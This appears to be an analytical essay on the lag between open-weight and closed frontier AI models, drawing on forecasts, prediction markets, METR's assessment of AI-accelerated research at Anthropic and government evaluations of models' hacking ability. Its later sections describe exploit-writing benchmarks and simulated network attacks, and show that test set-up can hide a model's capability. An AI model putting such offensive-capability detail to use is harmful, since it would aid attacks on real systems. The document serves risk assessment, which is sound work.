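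Cloutier and colleagues claim that the catch-up time halves in each era, which also implies a forecast. Open-weight models took 4.8 or 6 months to pass the first closed model of the current era, so they should take about 2.4 or 3 months in the next one. But it is hard to tell when an era has begun, and someone choosing its first model afterwards could pick whichever one fits the pattern.

### The lag in AI 2027

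*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is the best-known scenario of rapid AI progress, and it assumes a longer lag than analysts have measured since. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, the scenario's co-author Scott Alexander says the leading companies stay a year or two ahead of the best open models throughout the scenario. He did not consider this a bold prediction, because he thought they already had that lead and would keep it.

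The assumption was probably out of date even then. Epoch AI's estimate of about a year predates R1, which trailed the frontier by 130 days on the Progress Index. The longest of the main estimates for 2026, from private tests, is eight to ten months. The assumption has therefore been wrong so far for models the public can use, though the scenario's last years are still to come.

*AI 2027* barely mentions open models. *It Is Untenable* found that the term "open source" appears in it once, as something activists discuss, and that another well-known scenario, *How AI Might Take Over in 2 Years*, does not mention open models at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, replied that perhaps a minor laboratory would publish the equivalent of the February 2027 frontier model in 2028, which would be a lag of 11 to 22 months. He was not confident of this, and thought developers might not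 publish such a model at all because of the obvious risks.

### What experts expected

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel of 339 specialists from computer science, economics, industry and policy. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, report what these experts expected the best closed and open-weight models to score, on average, on four tests. Two were sets of FrontierMath problems, one of them much harder than the other, and the others were SWE-Bench Verified (software) and ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning). The median forecasts were:

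| Date | Best closed model | Best open-weight model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 (measured) | 30.0% | 17.2% | 12.8 points |
| End of 2025 | 35% | 20% | 15 points |
| End of 2027 | 50% | 37% | 13 points |
| End of 2030 | 70% | 53% | 17 points |

The forecasts imply a very long lag, even though the gap looks steady. If closed models rise evenly from 35% to 50% over two years, they pass 37% about three months into 2026. Open-weight models would reach 37% at the end of 2027, about 21 months later. The same calculation for the end of 2030 gives a lag of about 31 months. These figures are rough because they combine medians of separate answers, which may not match any one expert's forecast. Still, they are consistent with a long or growing lag, whereas most recent measurements show a short one.

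The forecast lag is long because the experts expected closed models to gain only 7.5 points a year until the end of 2027, and at that rate a 13-point gap amounts to a long delay. CAISI's results from spring 2026 suggest that scores rose faster. GPT-5.5 scored 81% on SWE-Bench Verified and 79% on ARC-AGI-2, so it would have averaged 40% even with zero on both FrontierMath sets. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 74% and 46% on the same two benchmarks, for an average of at least 30%. The experts had expected open-weight models to reach only 20% by the end of 2025.

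They may have forecast the gap more accurately than the scores. If V4 Pro did no better than GPT-5.5 on FrontierMath, the gap that spring was at least 10 points, which is consistent with the 13 to 15 they expected. A forecast can be about right on the gap in points but wrong by more than a year on the lag that gap implies.

Murphy and colleagues also collected the experts' reasons. Those who expected a wide gap cited the cost of computing, private data and the chance that a closed developer would make a breakthrough in model design and keep it secret. Several assumed that past lags of 6 to 22 months would continue. Those who expected a narrow gap thought that open developers would adopt the same techniques a little later. Many also thought that both open and closed models would soon score near 100% on some tests, especially SWE-Bench Verified, which would close the gap in scores even if the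 models were not equally good.

A panel of the general public expected less progress and a smaller gap, 8 points at the end of 2030. Superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events, largely agreed with the experts.

### What prediction markets expected

Apart from attempts to predict when open-weight models would match Claude Mythos at hacking, there are few prediction markets on the lag, and they are tiny. Their prices are closer to the opinions of a few enthusiasts than to the combined judgment of many people.

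Manifold's *Delay from the best "closed-source" model release to it being reproduced* forecasts the lag directly, and its expected value for 2027 was 9.3 months. Traders gave even odds that the lag would exceed six months, a 26% chance that it would exceed a year and an 18% chance that there would be none. The small chance of a very long lag pulls the expected value well above the median of six months. The question is not yet due, but that median is in line with the longer lags measured in 2026.

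Traders on the same site, Manifold, gave a 75% chance that open models would stay at least a year behind until 2030. The market, *Will open-source AI remain at least one year behind proprietary AI?*, took its premise from Alexander's account of *AI 2027*. One commenter objected to the word "remain" because the lag had not exceeded eight months since mid-2023. That understated the early lag, since Llama 2 was well short of GPT-3.5 and open models took more than a year to match GPT-4, but the objection was fair for 2025. Another commenter thought the year was meant only as a rough indication, which leaves it unclear what would settle the bet.

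Prediction markets on single models and tests are easier to check. Manifold's *Will we see an open source LLM model better than Opus 4.5* put the chance of this happening by the end of 2026 at 86%. In tests by Cloutier and colleagues, Kimi K2.6 had passed Opus 4.5 in April 2026. The market's condition was easy to meet, since the open-weight model had to win in only one major category of benchmark.

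Manifold's *Will the gap between open-weights and frontier models on GPQA Diamond* resolves yes if the gap is at most 7 percentage points at the end of 2026, and traders put the chance of that at 49%. When the market opened, Llama 3.1 405B trailed Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 8.3 points. In CAISI's tests of spring 2026, V4 Pro trailed GPT-5.5 by 6 points, so a yes looks more likely than not. But GPT-5.5 had already scored 96%, which leaves little room for a large gap, so a yes would be weak evidence of how far open-weight models lag.

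*Will there be a frontier open-source AI model on January 1* (RyanBeck, will_aldred and NMorrison, 2023), a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, drew 126 forecasters. The answer was no for 2024 and yes for 2025, and Metaculus annulled the question for 2026. On 1 January 2025 the best open-weight model, DeepSeek V3, was between three and a half and ten months behind the leader, depending on the index, so the yes makes sense only if "frontier" included models that far behind.

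FutureSearch's *Will an open-weight LLM be the single top-ranked/'best' model* (2026) is a more detailed forecast, apparently generated by AI. It gives a 35% to 45% chance that an open-weight model will take sole first place on a broad index at some point in 2027, which none had done by mid-2026. It gives only a 13% chance that open-weight models will hold first place for at least a quarter of the year, because the top model typically keeps its lead for about seven weeks. An open-weight model would need nearly two leads of that length to reach 91 days, while competing against several companies with far more computing power.

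### What a forecast has to specify

*You should forecast the future of AI* (Carlini, 2024) contains the question that comes closest to being properly scorable. It is a survey of about 30 questions in which people give probabilities or ranges they are 90% sure of. Carlini, a computer scientist, planned to remind them of their answers every January from 2026 to 2030. His question about the lag is the one Manifold copied for 2027.

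In this question, the gap runs from the day a closed model first became available to a broad audience to the day people could download an open-weight model that matches it. An open-weight model matches if it scores at least as high on average across a diverse range of benchmarks. If several open-weight models are only marginally apart, the earliest counts. The background to the question does not follow this rule. It describes GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 405B as about two years apart, which is roughly right counting from the end of GPT-4's training, but they were released only 16 months apart.

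Carlini's wording also leaves the choice of benchmarks open, and that choice can decide the result. *How far behind are open models?* found lags about four months longer on private tests than on public ones. The Intelligence Index and the ECI both change over time, so a forecast that uses either one needs to specify a fixed version and a fallback in case the index disappears. Manifold's *Will open LLMs match closed-source LLMs on coding* (2024) has a crude fallback, in which the market resolves at 50% if the leaderboard stops evaluating models.

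The comparison rule has to cover near-ties in scores, which account for the difference between Epoch AI's figures of four and six months. Forecasters also have to specify which kind of lag they are predicting for a given date. A prediction that the lag would be under 90 days on 3 December 2026 was right for Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag at release but wrong for the standing lag.

Unreleased models can affect the measured lag more than any of this. Cloutier and colleagues estimate that Anthropic released Claude Fable 114 days after it finished training Claude Mythos, assuming training ended in mid-February 2026. Counting from the end of training would add those 114 days to the lag at that level, which is more than Kimi K3's entire lag of 95 days. Outsiders seldom know when training ended, so a forecast that includes private models may describe the true frontier better but be impossible to score.

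A forecaster might give an 80% chance that on 3 December 2027 the best downloadable model will match a score on version 1 of the Progress Index that a publicly available closed model first reached between 60 and 180 days earlier. The range is only an illustration. A year later, anyone with the index could check whether the forecast had come true.

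## Does the same lag matter more when AI progress speeds up?

An open-weight model's lag is the number of months since the best closed models first reached the same abilities. A given lag means a larger gap in abilities when closed models improve faster, and in 2026 they improved unusually fast.

### Converting months into ability

A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete 50% of the time. If the horizon of the best closed models doubles every *D* months, it doubles *L*/*D* times during a lag of *L* months. The best closed model's horizon is then 2^(*L*/*D*) times as long as that of a model trailing it by *L* months.

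Most figures for *D* come from METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI models. In January 2026 METR (2026) put the doubling time for 2019 to 2025 at about seven months. Progress quickened towards the end of that period. The AI safety researcher ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, estimated about 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025. By November 2026 it was 3.6 months, according to Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The table shows how many times as long the closed model's tasks are at each of these rates:

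| Doubling time | 3-month lag | 4-month lag | 8-month lag | 12-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months (2019 to 2025) | 1.3 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 3.3 |
| 185 days (2024) | 1.4 | 1.6 | 2.5 | 3.9 |
| 135 days (2025) | 1.6 | 1.9 | 3.5 | 6.5 |
| 3.6 months (November 2026) | 1.8 | 2.2 | 4.7 | 10.1 |

A four-month lag now leaves a model about as far behind in ability as an eight-month lag did at the old rate of progress. To keep the gap in ability at a factor of 1.5, open-weight developers would have had to cut a four-month lag to about two months. On METR's newest tasks, the best public models reach time horizons of up to 27 hours, so a model four months behind would reach about 12.5 hours.

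The ratios between time horizons are more reliable than the horizons in hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyses METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. A systematic error in those human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but an error that affects all models alike cancels out of a ratio. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. With a 10% change, horizons would grow by a factor of between 2.0 and 2.4 in four months. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR's human testers were more skilled on the harder tasks, a possibility that remains untested.

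A doubling also doesn't always mean the same increase in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI models, while longer tasks get steadily harder with length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Earlier models with time horizons in the 2-to-30-minute range gained less ability from each doubling than today's models do, so the table may understate how much more a month of lag matters now. The table applies only to the kind of work METR measures, which is mostly software tasks with answers that a program can check.

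### Do Mozilla's figures imply parity?

In its September 2026 edition, Mozilla estimated the lag at 4.4 months and said that closed models could therefore complete tasks 1.74 times as long as open models could. This matches Mozilla's doubling time of 5.5 months for closed models, since 2^(4.4/5.5) = 1.74. With METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, the same lag would give a factor of 2.3.

Mozilla also gives a doubling time of 3.9 months for open-weight models. Closed models are 0.8 doublings ahead (4.4 ÷ 5.5), but they gain 1/5.5 of a doubling each month while open-weight models gain 1/3.9, so the lead shrinks by about 0.075 doublings a month. At these rates, it would reach zero in just under eleven months, in the summer of 2027, and open-weight models would then move ahead.

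Mozilla's fit is a poor basis for expecting parity. Mozilla calls it a simplified reproduction of METR's data, and METR has tested few open-weight models. The log in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* runs to May 2026, but the only open-weight models it lists are DeepSeek's R1 and V3, some Qwen models, gpt-oss-120b and, most recently, Kimi K2 Thinking, which METR added in November 2025. A trend through so few models mostly reflects the months in which open-weight developers were catching up on reasoning.

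The estimates for closed models are uncertain too. Mozilla uses a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, but Cotra (2026) notes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR's 95% interval for that model runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. That interval is too wide to show whether one model is ahead of another by a factor of 1.74. And if closed models' horizons double every 3.6 months instead of every 5.5, while those of open-weight models double every 3.9 months, as Mozilla estimates, the gap slowly widens instead of closing.

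### A shorter lag without catching up

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, argued in *On Kimi K3* (July 2026) that open-weight models were fewer months behind the frontier than before, "but the months are denser now". He put Kimi K3 at least four months behind and guessed six. His example was AISI's estimate of the lag on short hacking tasks, which had fallen from 6–10 months in 2025 to 4–7 in 2026. He thought both ranges represented roughly the same amount of progress.

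METR's doubling times mostly bear him out. At the rates for 2025 and late 2026, 6–10 months of the earlier progress is equivalent to about 5–8 months of the later. Open-weight models did gain some ground, but more than half of the apparent catching up came from the faster pace. (These are rates for software tasks in general, so the comparison is loose.)

What happens to the lag when progress speeds up depends on when the followers speed up. Suppose that open-weight models trail by four months and that the closed models' doubling time suddenly halves, from 3.6 months to 1.8. A year later, the position would be:

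| Future | When open-weight models speed up | Lag | Closed model's tasks are longer by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant lag | Four months after closed models | 4 months | 4.7 |
| Constant capability gap | At the same time | 2 months | 2.2 |
| Divergence | Not at all | 8 months | 22 |

The lag alone is misleading in two of these cases. If the lag stays constant, the capability gap more than doubles, but the lag doesn't show it. If the capability gap stays constant, the lag halves, so open-weight models seem to be catching up even though they are as far behind in capability as before.

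Since spring 2026, the evidence has looked most like the constant capability gap. The highest ECI score was 159.4 on 23 April, when OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro. It reached 174 with Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. That is about 27 points a year, nearly twice the 14 that Epoch AI had measured since late 2024. But the gap between open and closed models did not grow, at least until the autumn. Mozilla put it at 5 ECI points on 1 September, compared with Epoch AI's average of 8 for January to May. On Raschka's index, the lag at release fell from 95 days for Kimi K3 to 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

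The evidence is thin. The estimate of a faster pace relies on two record scores, and between them Epoch AI changed how it calculates the index, which moved the scores of stronger models by about a point on average. Bogaart and colleagues call Fable 5.2's result one data point. The 5-point gap was also measured on a single day, before Fable 5.2 was released.

### Does automated research favour whoever is ahead?

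The main argument for divergence is that AI now helps to build AI. It has four premises:

1. AI speeds up AI research, and better models speed it up more.
2. The developer with the best model can use it before its followers have anything as good.
3. No other shortage, such as too little computing for experiments, holds research back so much that better assistants stop helping.
4. What the leader learns reaches followers too slowly to cancel its advantage.

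If all four hold, the leader improves faster, which gives it still better assistants, and its lead grows.

**AI speeds up research.** The best evidence comes from Anthropic, where METR staff spent eleven weeks between August and October 2026. They saw internal data, including benchmark scores for unreleased models, and interviewed about fifteen employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports the results, which Anthropic had the right to redact. The main estimate is that scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams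 Building AI* (2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the explanation.

The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. Other reasonable analyses of the scores give anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations from METR for this difference. Anthropic's older scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. A third possible explanation is that Anthropic is accelerating more than its rivals, as the argument for divergence would predict.

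METR's estimate is still more reliable than a company's own claims. In May, METR (2026) concluded that an earlier Anthropic staff survey on AI use was weak evidence about the level of risk, because of its small sample and the way it framed its questions. Anthropic's public statements were also more cautious than its private figures. In August it said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), METR used the private version of the same report to calculate a value of 1.97 for one of the leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

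Google DeepMind's account is different. In October 2026, Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* reported that the company had found no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company credited one new model's unusually high score to more computing and organisational investment. But in late November, The News International quoted Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, as calling AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains. The two statements are hard to reconcile, so they are weak evidence for either side.

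Kwa, a researcher at METR, argues that the large rise in Anthropic's code output need not mean an equal rise in research progress. If researchers spend half their time on work other than coding, and AI does not speed up that work, even instant coding would only double the pace of research. METR's tests of judgement suggest that this other work is still hard for AI. When models designed new evaluations for METR, its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

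Forecasters disagree about how far this will go. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, published an update whose writers all thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. But their main evidence was an estimate of the speed-up at one company, so the forecast adds little independent support. The same month Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argued in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on people and organisations than on capability. They take the automation of AI research seriously, but they see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. If people still have to choose what to investigate, having a better model helps the leader less.

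**The leader has better assistants.** Followers have strong but older ones, and how much that matters depends on how quickly the assistants are becoming useful. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude had led 26% of its research and development work in August, compared with under 1% in February. If that is right, a developer whose assistants were six months behind would have got almost nothing from them, while one two months behind might have got a good part of the benefit. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and nobody has published a similar figure for an open-weight developer. Unless the leader blocks them, followers can also rent its public models for their own programming, so they are behind only by however long the leader keeps its best model to itself.

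**Experiments need compute.** Even if an assistant can write an experiment in a minute, running it still takes time and computing power. This limits how much the leaders can gain from a better model, but it barely helps the followers, because the leaders have far more computing power. If compute becomes the main bottleneck, the lag will depend more on chips and less on who has the best assistant. Lorica says METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of bottlenecks (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*), so outsiders cannot judge how strong that finding is.

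Ideas leak, but Anthropic evidently thinks that its methods would help competitors and that it can keep at least some of those methods secret. It redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

In Gan's model of copying, a follower absorbs about 11% of the leader's advantage each month. The gap stops growing when the amount absorbed each month equals a month of the leader's progress. This happens when the follower is about nine months behind (1 ÷ 0.11), or less if it also does its own research. If the leader doubles its speed, the gap in ability settles at twice the size, but the maximum lag is still about nine months. If secrecy halved the share that followers absorb, the maximum lag would rise to about eighteen months.

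The reasoning doesn't depend on the exact percentage. The lag will grow without limit only if copying slows while the leader speeds up, and the public record for 2026 shows no clear sign that copying is slowing. If it does slow, the most likely cause is that developers keep their best models private, since a follower cannot distil from a model it cannot query.

### Models that exist but are not public

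Every public estimate of the lag leaves out the models that closed developers use only internally, because outsiders cannot test them. Epoch AI warns that leading developers sometimes hold back their most capable models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons, so its figures may understate the gap. METR's time-horizon page gives results only for models that are already public.

Mowshowitz reports that including newer internal models raised the estimate of Anthropic's acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9 times. He thinks someone looking only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old pace.

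Developers rarely say when they finished a model, but some delays are known or have good estimates:

| Model | Starting point | Public release | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI finishes training, August 2022 | March 2023 | 218 days |
| o3 | OpenAI announces the model, 20 December 2024 | 16 April 2025 | 117 days |
| Claude Mythos, released to the public as Fable | Anthropic finishes training, mid-February 2026 (estimate) | 9 June 2026 | 114 days |

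These are slightly different kinds of delay. OpenAI must have had some version of o3 before it announced the model, and may have improved it before release. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview from 24 February, 105 days before the public got Fable. Delays can also be long when releases are frequent, because a company can release a new model every two months even if each is already four months old.

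An outsider can put rough bounds on the true lag without access to internal models. The true lag is at least as long as the public lag, because a closed model must exist before its developer can release it. If no developer holds a model for more than *H* days before somebody releases one at least as good, the true lag is at most the public lag plus *H*.

On 3 December 2026, the public lag of Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days. If *H* is 117 days, like the delay for o3, the true lag was between three and seven months. Using GPT-4's delay of 218 days instead would raise the upper limit to about ten months. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, a three-month lag means the best closed model can handle tasks 1.8 times as long, and a seven-month lag means 3.8 times as long. Most of the uncertainty about how far open-weight models trail the real frontier may therefore come from unreleased models rather than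 the choice of index.

Open-weight developers have unreleased models too. Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro twelve days before it published the weights and must have had it for some time before that. This delay doesn't affect how long the public waits for a downloadable model, but it matters for the race in automated research, where each company uses its own newest model, so the follower's release delay partly offsets the leader's.

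Developers could help narrow these bounds without revealing their methods. METR has already seen benchmark scores for Anthropic's internal models. A developer could let an evaluator publish only the date when an internal model first matched the score of the company's current public model.

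## How quickly did advanced hacking ability reach open-weight models?

Evaluators have measured the spread of hacking more closely than that of any other dangerous ability. Government institutes in Britain, the United States and Japan all test for it, and a program can usually check whether an attack worked. There is also a clear starting date, 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but withheld it from general release and offered it only for defensive work, as Chmura (2026) recounts in *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*.

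An exploit is a program that takes advantage of a software flaw. According to Anthropic's *exploit evals*, Mythos Preview could find complex flaws, but the company worried more about its ability to write exploits for them and combine these into complete attacks. No public test of exploit writing was hard enough to measure these abilities, so Anthropic had the model look for unknown flaws and write exploits for them. This did not produce a standard score for comparing later models, so people can reasonably disagree about when an open-weight model has matched Mythos Preview.

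### Forecasts from June 2026

In June, Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor who writes about AI, estimated that open models were 8 to 12 months behind the frontier, while Ramez Naam, a technologist and author, put the lag at about four months. If those lags applied to Mythos Preview, an open-weight model would match it between December 2026 and April 2027 by Mollick's estimate, and in early August 2026 by Naam's.

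Z.ai's founder also predicted that an open model would rival Anthropic's Fable before the end of the year, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that the dispute over restricting Mythos no longer mattered because open-weight models were closing the gap anyway.

Test results from that time also supported Mollick. CAISI tested GLM-5.2, which Z.ai had released in June, on ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. The benchmark consists of 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code. For each flaw, the model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the fix, and has to build the most powerful exploit it can. Its score is the share it reaches of sixteen possible goals, which range from causing a crash to running code of the attacker's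 choice.

GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%, compared with 57.2% for Mythos Preview. It also trailed two publicly available closed models, Claude Opus 4.8 (38.1%) and GPT-5.5 (40.7%). CAISI had switched off the closed models' external safeguards to test them, so the scores reflect the models' abilities. With those safeguards on, the closed models would have given the public less help with hacking.

### Single tasks and whole networks

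Britain's AISI put the lag at four to seven months in its July estimate, down from six to ten for most of 2025. The estimate combines two kinds of test, and the lag was longer on one than on the other.

The first kind is a set of 70 narrow tasks, each testing a particular skill, such as analysing a program or breaking weak encryption. AISI sorted them by the experience a person would need. Eighteen suit a technical person new to security, 25 require one to three years of experience, 19 require three to ten years and 8 require more than ten. Each model had five attempts at each task. At all four levels of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

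CAISI, using different tests, also found GLM-5.2 similar to Opus 4.6 in hacking, so the four-month figure for that model is fairly solid. The nonprofit SaferAI similarly found that GLM-5.2 was a few months behind leading closed models on hacking and biology tasks, as reported in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. GLM-5.2's lag in hacking was shorter than the six months CAISI found for its overall ability.

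The second kind of test is an attack on a simulated network. The main one, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that an expert would need 20 hours to complete it. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. GLM-5.2 kept up with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not among the best closed models at hacking even when it was new. So V4 Pro was at least seven months behind on this test, and probably more.

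AISI says a model may stall because it lacks the skill for a particular step or because it can't keep a long plan going, and the number of steps it completes doesn't show which. Small differences in reliability may also contribute, because they compound over many steps. A model that succeeds at each step 98% of the time would complete 32 steps in 52% of its runs, while one that succeeds 95% of the time would do so in 19%. A difference of three percentage points would be hard to detect across 70 separate tasks. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has far fewer simulated networks than narrow tasks.

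The open-weight models were much cheaper to run. At the developers' list prices, a full-length attempt at a network cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. On narrow tasks that Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 both always solved, Opus cost $15.17 per task and GLM cost $6.12. Somebody could make about 70 attempts with V4 Pro for the price of one with Opus, but repeated attempts don't help if the model cannot do a necessary step at all. AISI also thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models, because it did not adjust its set-up to improve their performance.

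### Kimi K3

The British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 together in July, a week after Moonshot announced it. On most general indexes it was the strongest open-weight model yet, and by one composite it had no lag at all. In hacking, however, it was well behind. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* gives these results for The Last Ones:

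| Model | Average step reached, of 32 | Complete attacks in 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 11 | – |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 |
| Most capable American models | 28.5 | 6 and 7 |

On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The most serious outcome in that test is arbitrary code execution, where the attacker can run any code in the target program. Kimi K3 achieved this on none of the 41 flaws, while the most capable models averaged 20.

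Kimi K3's one complete network attack in ten attempts may matter more than the averages. With so few attempts, the true success rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. If it is 10%, an attacker who made 22 independent attempts would have a 90% chance of succeeding at least once. But the simulation has no defenders, does not penalise the model for setting off alarms, and was deliberately built with a route to the goal. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks by itself if someone directs it to and gives it a way in.

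They did not convert these results into months. On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 scored between GLM-5.2 and the public closed models of that spring, far below Mythos Preview. Naam's estimate of four months looked too short at the end of July, when that time had almost passed.

### GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and published the weights about two weeks later, after further safety checks. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, and that Z.ai attributes all the improvement to additional training. In part of that training, the model practised finding security flaws in controlled environments (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026).

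The change in its ExploitBench score was dramatic. The table also shows how far scores for the same model can vary between evaluators:

| Model | Available from | CAISI (alone or with AISI) | Japan's AI Safety Institute | Z.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | June 2026 | 21.4% and 24% | 21.0% | – |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | July 2026 | 32% | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May 2026 | 38.1% | 32.6% | – |
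| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 40.7% | – | – |
| GLM-5.3 (open-weight) | August 2026 | About 61%, best of three attempts | 52.1% | 54.4% |
| Claude Mythos Preview (restricted) | April 2026 | 57.2% | – | – |
| Claude Mythos 5 (restricted) | June 2026 | – | – | 78.0% |

Japan's institute nearly missed the improvement. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 at first scored 3.8%, below the 17.5% of its predecessor, GLM-5.2. GLM-5.3 had submitted nothing for marking on 32 of the 41 tasks, according to the logs. After the institute changed three settings in the program that runs the model, GLM-5.3's score rose to 52.1% and GLM-5.2's to 21.0%. The institute could not tell which setting had made the difference.

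An evaluator who stopped after the first run would have concluded that GLM-5.3 was almost harmless. The institute warns that a model may still have an ability that a test fails to reveal, because people who run an open-weight model can change the set-up. The 41 tasks cost about $679 in total, or $17 each.

The test could also overstate the models' hacking ability. It runs V8 without the other protections of a real browser, though Epoch AI later used GLM-5.3 to produce working exploits for six releases of Firefox. The flaws in ExploitBench were also public, so any of the models could have been trained on descriptions of them.

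CAISI published its own assessment on 17 September. It found that GLM-5.3 was the most capable open-weight model for hacking at the time and trailed the leading American models by about four months, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). A month later, Barry used Epoch AI's specialised hacking index to put the lag at six to seven months.

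These two estimates may be closer than they look. In the October issue of *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart described the result as a comparison between today's best open-weight model and the closed models of six to seven months earlier. That dates the closed models to late March or April, around when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. If CAISI counted back from GLM-5.3's release, its four months also lead to April. Both estimates would then describe about the same level of ability, with Epoch AI measuring the lag as of October and CAISI measuring it at GLM-5.3's release. But if Epoch AI also counted from the release, its estimate leads back to January or February, before Mythos Preview existed, and the two results conflict.

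GLM-5.3 came out two months after GLM-5.2 and scored more than twice as high on ExploitBench. As AISI had warned in July, the lag measured on one model was a poor guide to the next model's lag. The improvement did not require a larger model. Exploit writing suits reinforcement learning because a program can check whether an exploit works, and a developer that trains for it can apparently improve its models very fast.

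### What counts as matching Mythos?

GLM-5.3 has nearly matched Mythos Preview at writing exploits. In Anthropic's own tests, it produced working attacks in 12% of attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos, according to AsiaOne. Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests*, specifies that this was the April model, not its successor, Mythos 5. On ExploitBench, Japan's institute and Z.ai scored GLM-5.3 three to five points below Mythos Preview. Two evaluators' scores for Claude Opus 4.8 differ by at least that much, so it is uncertain which of the two models is better. CAISI's higher score for GLM-5.3 does not settle the question, because CAISI took the best of three attempts, which raises a score.

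Mythos Preview was the first closed model in the table to reach GLM-5.3's level. GLM-5.3's weights came out a little under five months after Mythos Preview was announced. However, Mythos Preview was never open to the public. The first public model to reach that level was Claude Fable 5, which came out in June and shares its underlying model with Mythos 5. Measured from that release, the lag was under three months.

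GLM-5.3 is further behind on the most severe outcome, arbitrary code execution, which it achieved on 7 of the 41 flaws in the Japanese test. The leading models had averaged 20 in July. Baptista and Chen of Reuters also describe a timed test in which, by Z.ai's own figures, GLM-5.3 completed 105 attack-development tasks in two hours and Mythos 5 completed 181. After six hours, the totals were 130 and 247. Mythos 5 gained far more from the extra four hours, which fits AISI's finding that open-weight models fall further behind on long tasks.

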